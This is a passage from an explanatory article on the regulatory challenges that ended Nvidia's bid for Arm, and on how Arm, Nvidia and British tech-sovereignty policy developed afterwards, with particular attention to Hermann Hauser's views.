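On 2 December 2021 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two US competition authorities, voted 4–0 to sue to block the deal. Its complaint covered three worldwide markets: advanced driver-assistance systems, smart network cards and Arm-based processors for cloud computing companies. The last was narrower than the CMA's market for all data centre processors. This made x86's dominance a less direct answer to the FTC's case, although Nvidia and Arm could still argue that the market should include x86.

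The FTC alleged that the deal would give Nvidia access to confidential information that licensees shared with Arm when they needed help designing and testing their chips, and that licensees would lose trust in Arm as a result. It also alleged that Arm would abandon useful innovations if they threatened Nvidia's business. In its complaint, the FTC noted that people in the industry often called Arm the "Switzerland" of semiconductors. Hauser made the same comparison, but the FTC did not attribute it to him.

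The FTC may issue a complaint when it has "reason to believe" that a company is breaking the law, and it must then prove its case. Nvidia, SoftBank and Arm filed a 49-page response, *Answer and Defenses of Respondents* (2021), on 21 December. An administrative trial was due to begin on 9 August 2022.

The European Commission opened an in-depth investigation in October 2021, which eMarketer's *Nvidia terminates bid to buy Arm* (2022) calls formal. In early December, the deal was also still under review in China, Japan and South Korea, according to the law firm WSGR's briefing *FTC Sues NVIDIA to Block ARM Acquisition* (2021).

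### National security in Britain

On 19 April 2021 the culture secretary, Oliver Dowden, intervened in the deal on national security grounds. In a letter to the Commons business committee, Dowden (2021) wrote that national security "is or may be" relevant to the purchase, but he did not say what the risk was. His notice required the CMA to report to him on competition and to summarise what others told it about security.

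Six third parties made submissions on security. Some warned that American export rules would apply to Arm, or that Britain would become more dependent on the United States. One feared that Nvidia would become a "single gatekeeper" for essential computing technology and an obvious target for attack. Another said a foreign regulator might demand some control over Arm's technology as a condition of approval. The CMA summarised these views without endorsing them. Dowden's department was preparing its own advice, which was to include a report from the National Cyber Security Centre.

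Nvidia also offered commitments to the government to spend more on research at Arm in Britain and to build two AI centres and a supercomputer there. The CMA noted that these commitments would last only five years and would be as hard to enforce as the promises on licensing.

On 16 November Dowden's successor referred the deal for a Phase 2 investigation. The law required the minister to accept the CMA's Phase 1 findings on competition when making that decision. The companies abandoned the deal before the investigation ended, so no published decision settled whether Nvidia's ownership of Arm would have endangered national security.

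### The end of the deal

Nvidia and SoftBank terminated their agreement on 8 February 2022. They blamed "significant regulatory challenges" and said that Arm would prepare for a stock market listing (NVIDIA and SoftBank, 2022). NTD reported that SoftBank kept Nvidia's $1.25bn deposit and Nvidia kept a 20-year Arm licence. The FTC dismissed its complaint.

Seven weeks earlier, the companies had told the CMA that Arm would struggle on the stock market because of its finances. Now SoftBank and Arm forecast record revenues and profits for the year and described "a very highly profitable and cash-generative business", words that the FTC quoted in its statement on the termination. SoftBank had reason to present Arm pessimistically while defending the sale to Nvidia and optimistically once it needed other investors, so neither description is a neutral assessment of Arm's prospects.

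### How far the authorities agreed with Hauser

The regulators came closest to Hauser's view on the question of Arm's neutrality. The CMA provisionally found that Nvidia would have the ability and the incentive to use Arm against Nvidia's competitors, and the FTC alleged the same. Neither they nor the European Commission made a final ruling. The CMA did not adopt Hauser's larger prediction of a near-monopoly in microprocessors. Its findings concerned particular markets, and it expected Intel and AMD to remain independent of Arm's designs in data centres. Jobs and national ownership were not grounds in the competition cases.

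There is little evidence that Hauser's campaign influenced the outcome. Dowden's letter, the CMA's report and the FTC's announcement do not mention him. One anonymous submission to the CMA described Arm as Britain's "sole remaining bargaining chip in the struggle for Technology Sovereignty". This resembles Hauser's argument in his open letter, reported by Sifted, that Britain needed "trade weapons to bargain with". He and BCS had sent the CMA a submission on sovereignty that January, so the anonymous submission may well be theirs. But the CMA had to summarise relevant security submissions whether or not it found them persuasive.

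In October 2020 Reaction wrote that Hauser's letter to Tugendhat would have strengthened the government's decision to intervene, and that Dominic Cummings was understood to be sympathetic. It named no source for either claim. Cummings left Downing Street in November 2020, five months before Dowden intervened. ITPro's *UK gov under pressure to block Nvidia's Arm takeover* describes calls for intervention from across the industry, so Hauser was far from alone.

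## What happened to Arm after the deal collapsed

Hauser had wanted the Nvidia deal stopped, and it collapsed in February 2022. In an interview afterwards, he said that Nvidia had no technical reason to buy Arm, because it could already build good chips under licence. He could see only two motives. Nvidia would have become the only firm to use Arm's technology without paying for it, and it could have steered Arm's designs to suit its own graphics chips. He still wanted the British government to take a stake that would let it block a future foreign takeover.

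By June he thought it was too late. In UKTN's *UK left it too late to take golden share in Arm*, he said ministers should have acted "a long time ago" and compared a new attempt to closing the gate after the horse has bolted. The government had lost most of its leverage. Ministers could have bargained for a golden share while Nvidia's bid was pending, because SoftBank needed their approval for the sale, but it could list Arm in New York without their consent.

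Boris Johnson reportedly wrote to SoftBank that spring to ask for a London listing. Hauser favoured listing in both London and New York. He told BBC radio on 5 May that London was "too small for a company the size of Arm", according to Computer Weekly's *London’s too small for Arm IPO, says Hermann Hauser*. He said it had too few analysts who understood technology companies and lacked New York's prestige. In 2020, he had wanted London to be the main exchange.

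In September 2022 Hauser told a conference in London that there was "no chance in hell that Britain could ever become technologically sovereign", according to Bloomberg's *ARM Founder Sees ‘No Chance in Hell’ UK Getting Tech Sovereignty* (2022). He meant that Britain could not own every technology it needs, which was the subject of the first of the three questions he had put to Tom Tugendhat. He wanted Britain and the rest of Europe to work together to secure "our own independent access to critical technologies". He gave the example of chip-design software, which he said Donald Trump had used as a weapon against other countries, including Britain.

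Hauser described the alternative at a conference run by EIT Digital, an EU-funded innovation network. According to Science|Business' *Leading tech investor Hermann Hauser says Europe’s approach to technology sovereignty*, he said that the United States, China and the EU were each building a "technology sovereignty circle", but that only Europe had a good way of welcoming other countries into its own. Britain, having left the EU, would be one of those countries. Even inside the circle, it would have depended on American design software, at least until European firms developed a substitute.

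### The New York listing

SoftBank listed Arm on Nasdaq in September 2023 at $51 a share, which valued the company at about $55bn. It sold only about a tenth of the shares and still owns most of the company. The listing did not give Arm the independence Hauser had sought, because SoftBank can still outvote all other shareholders combined and could sell its majority to another buyer. The two companies have also moved closer together. In November 2026 Arm announced that its chief executive, Rene Haas, would also become SoftBank's vice chairman, according to TechPowerUp's *Arm CEO Rene Haas Affirms Long-Term Commitment*.

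Hauser has explained the loss of the London listing in several ways. CRN's *Arm Co-Founder Blames Brexit For US Nasdaq Listing* reported in 2023 that he partly blamed "Brexit idiocy" but acknowledged that New York was a much deeper market. In Sifted's *'We're responsible for the survival of Apple'* (2024), he left out Brexit and said there was "no alternative to NASDAQ" because no European exchange could handle "a $55bn offering". But $55bn was the value of the whole company, and SoftBank raised only about $5bn. Arm had also traded in both London and New York before 2016, so a joint listing was at least possible.

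In his most recent account, at the SXSW festival in London in 2026, Hauser blamed investors. He said that Britain's big fund managers had laughed at the chance to buy Arm again at $50bn because they doubted that a European company could grow much from there. "Well, now it's $410bn", he added, according to Computer Weekly's *SXSW 26* (2026). If he is right about the fund managers, Arm would have struggled to find British buyers for a London listing even if ministers had done everything he asked.

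### Arm's growth without Nvidia

Nvidia's original offer was worth $40bn, and its rising share price later pushed that as high as $80bn, according to Clarke in *Arm CEO replaced as ‘unwanted’ sale to Nvidia is cancelled*. Arm's listing price of $55bn was therefore disappointing compared with the deal SoftBank had lost. By August 2024, Arm was worth $136bn. Hauser gave the $410bn figure himself in 2026, and the shares have since been lower. They reached $322 in September, according to Insider Monkey's *Arm Holdings (ARM) Soars 17% on Ambitious $2B Revenue Goal*. At that price, the company is worth about $350bn, almost nine times Nvidia's first offer.

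Some of that increase may come from enthusiasm for anything connected with AI. Hauser said in August 2026 that some valuations had "clearly gotten ahead of themselves", according to The Next Web's *Arm's co-founder says AI will create more value than any revolution*. Nvidia and Arm predicted that Arm would cut its investment if it became a listed company, and Arm's revenue and spending are a better test of that prediction.

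Arm's revenue was about $2.7bn in the year to March 2023, the last before its listing. It grew by more than 20% in each of the next three years, to $4.92bn. The average number of employees rose from 7,676 to 9,024 in the last of those years, according to Arm (2026). Research and development cost $857m in the quarter to September 2026, or 59% of revenue. Much of that was pay in shares, and without it and some other items the figure was $547m, 17% more than a year before.

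The predicted cuts have not happened. But they were expected to result from pressure by stock market investors, who own only a small part of Arm. Nvidia and Arm had also expected SoftBank to leave, but it has stayed. Arm has grown without Nvidia, but it has not yet shown that it could do so without a controlling owner willing to wait for profits.

The companies' forecast was most wrong about data centres. They had expected investors to push Arm out of this market, in which Intel and AMD supplied more than 95% of processors. Among the largest cloud companies, Arm-based processors had a 15% share in 2024 and more than 50% in 2025, and Arm expects more than 60% by the end of 2026, according to 凤凰网's *Arm第二财季营收14.43亿美元增27%，GAAP净利润1.30亿美元降45%* (2026). These are Arm's own figures, and they exclude servers bought by ordinary businesses and smaller cloud firms, so they cannot be compared directly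 with the earlier 95%. Still, Arm has clearly gained share. Arm (2026) told its shareholders in July that, according to the market researcher IDC, spending on Arm-based servers with AI chips had overtaken spending on x86 servers with AI chips.

Most of this growth came from Arm's customers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft each designed Arm-based processors for their own data centres. Hauser had explained in his May 2022 radio interview why this was attractive to Amazon. It paid Arm only "single-figure royalties" on its Graviton processor, while Intel earned a gross margin of 60%, so Amazon got its most expensive component "for half the price". The total also includes Nvidia's Arm-based processors, so Nvidia helped to build the alternative to x86 that it had promised regulators, but as a licensee rather than as Arm's owner.

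Nvidia and Arm were more accurate about phones, which they had called a saturated market. In the quarter to September 2026, Arm's revenue rose 27% to $1.44bn, while net profit fell 45% to $130m. Royalties rose only 8%, because expensive memory chips were holding back smartphone sales. Hsiao (2026), in *Arm's quarterly revenue rises 27% as licensing outpaces smartphone-weighed royalties*, noted that most of the revenue growth came from licensing deals rather than recurring royalties. Licence income depends heavily on when a few large customers sign, so one good quarter is a poor guide to the next.

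### Arm's own chips and its dispute with Qualcomm

On 24 March 2026 Arm introduced the AGI CPU, a data centre processor meant to work alongside AI chips. With it, Arm began "selling its own chips for the first time" (Stratechery, *An Interview with Arm CEO Rene Haas About Selling Chips*). Meta helped develop the processor and is the lead customer. OpenAI and the chip maker Cerebras are also building it into their systems, according to Arm (2026). Commercial deliveries should begin between January and March 2027.

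Arm now competes with companies that depend on its designs. Nvidia is selling a new Arm-based server processor, Vera, and Qualcomm has announced one, the Dragonfly C1000. Amazon rents out servers that use its Graviton chips rather than selling the chips, and it has agreed to deploy tens of millions of Graviton cores for Meta. Arm describes its own chip as "another way" for customers to use its technology, but it could now favour that chip over its customers' products.

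Arm's motive to do so is still fairly weak. It reports customer demand for more than $2bn of AGI CPUs over the two years to March 2028, while licences and royalties brought in $4.9bn in a single year. The CMA weighed the revenue from chips against the licensing revenue at risk, and by that reasoning Arm has far more to lose than to gain by driving licensees away. Nvidia had less to lose relative to what it could gain, because its chip business was already much larger than Arm's licensing business in 2021. Arm's motive could grow if its chips sell well, because a finished processor brings in many times the royalty on someone else's.

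Qualcomm's dispute with Arm predates the AGI CPU. In August 2022 Arm sued Qualcomm over Nuvia, a start-up Qualcomm had bought for its processor engineers. Arm argued that Nuvia's licence did not pass to Qualcomm without Arm's consent, so Qualcomm could not use Nuvia's designs. Qualcomm replied that its own architecture licence covered them. In October 2024, weeks before the trial, Arm gave notice that it would cancel that licence too, but later withdrew the notice. In December 2024 a Delaware jury found that Qualcomm's chips were properly licensed, and in September 2025 the judge rejected Arm's remaining claim.

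Qualcomm also complained to competition authorities in the United States, the European Union and South Korea, according to press reports in March 2025. It accused Arm of restricting access to technology that it had long licensed openly, which Arm denied. South Korean officials inspected Arm's Seoul office that November. The complaint is weak evidence because Qualcomm was in a lawsuit with Arm, and the inspection does not establish that Arm did anything wrong. The licence notice is stronger evidence, because it shows that Arm threatened to cut off one of its largest customers without Nvidia's involvement.

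SoftBank has changed as well. Hauser attributed its good behaviour in 2020 to its being a financial investor that made no chips. It has since bought two chip companies, Graphcore in 2024 and Ampere, which makes Arm-based server processors, in 2025. Arm's neutrality can evidently erode even under an owner that had no reason to undermine it at first. Hauser's golden share would not have helped, because it would have let the government veto a sale of Arm but not a product launch. Regulators could not use merger law to intervene in the launch either, because Arm had not changed hands.

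Arm's licensees have not left so far. Qualcomm chose Arm's instruction set for its new server processor even after years in court with Arm, and Google and Microsoft are expanding their use of it. They may still trust Arm, or moving their software elsewhere may cost too much. The CMA heard in 2021 that the alternatives were weak, which makes their staying weaker evidence of trust.

### Nvidia's rise as a licensee

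Hauser had warned that buying Arm could give Nvidia a near-monopoly in microprocessors. Nvidia came to dominate AI chips without buying Arm, and by March 2026 it was the most valuable company in the world, according to Stratechery's *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Accelerated Computing* (2026). Its power comes mainly from its graphics chips and the software written for them, neither of which depended on owning Arm.

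Nvidia has also had little trouble getting the processors it wanted. When the deal ended, Jensen Huang said Nvidia would remain "a proud licensee for decades to come". Vera, the successor to the Grace processor that Hauser criticised in 2021, was in full production by July 2026, and Nvidia has introduced an Arm-based PC platform, RTX Spark. Clarke wrote in 2022 that owning Arm would give Nvidia little that it could not pursue as a licensee. Events support both that claim and Hauser's view that Nvidia had no technical need for the purchase. They also suggest that Hauser overestimated how much Nvidia's rise would depend on Arm.

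They do not show that the purchase would have been harmless. Google and Amazon, now among Nvidia's main competitors in AI chips, pair the chips they design with Arm-based processors. Google is replacing x86 processors with its Arm-based Axion in the systems that run its next AI chips. If Nvidia had bought Arm, it would now control the Arm designs used in its rivals' AI systems. This makes the foreclosure argument stronger than it was in 2021, when Arm's share of data centres was still tiny and regulators had little reason to dwell on the issue.

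### British policy on technology sovereignty

When Hauser made his "no chance in hell" remark, the government had promised a semiconductor strategy but not published it. The Register's *Arm founder says the UK has no chance of tech sovereignty* contrasted this with the $52bn American CHIPS Act and a €43bn European equivalent. The British strategy, published in 2023, was worth £1bn. Ministers had meanwhile become more willing to intervene in takeovers. In November 2022 they ordered the Chinese-owned company Nexperia to sell most of its stake in Newport Wafer Fab, a Welsh chip factory, more than a year after the purchase.

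In its 2025 industrial strategy, the government promised "sovereign capabilities" in AI, quantum computing and the life sciences. It has since set up an AI sovereignty fund and invested in a supercomputer in Edinburgh. But it has refused to say which technologies Britain must control, saying that a list would harm national security.

In 2026 the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee criticised that silence. It wanted to ensure that Britain could not lose access to key technologies "at the whim of a foreign government", according to Pinsent Masons' *Tech sovereignty*. It gave the recent example of American export controls that had stopped the AI company Anthropic from offering its latest models to people who were not US citizens. Hauser warned of this kind of decision in 2020, although he expected it to affect Arm's designs.

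The committee asked ministers to explain how they would balance domestic capability, dependence on trusted partners and membership of wider alliances. Those options roughly match Hauser's three questions, which he still uses. In ESMT Berlin's podcast *How Europe can protect itself from technological colonialism*, he discussed them alongside "the illusion of self-sufficiency", a phrase from the programme notes. In August 2026 he told CNBC that Europe should keep its partnership with the United States without becoming "a technology colony of the U.S."

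MPs also found that British technology companies still lack large domestic investors for their later stages of growth, so other countries often profit from their inventions. Hauser described the same problem at SXSW, where he said he had been involved in twelve start-ups that reached a value of $1bn and "every one of them ended up in the US".
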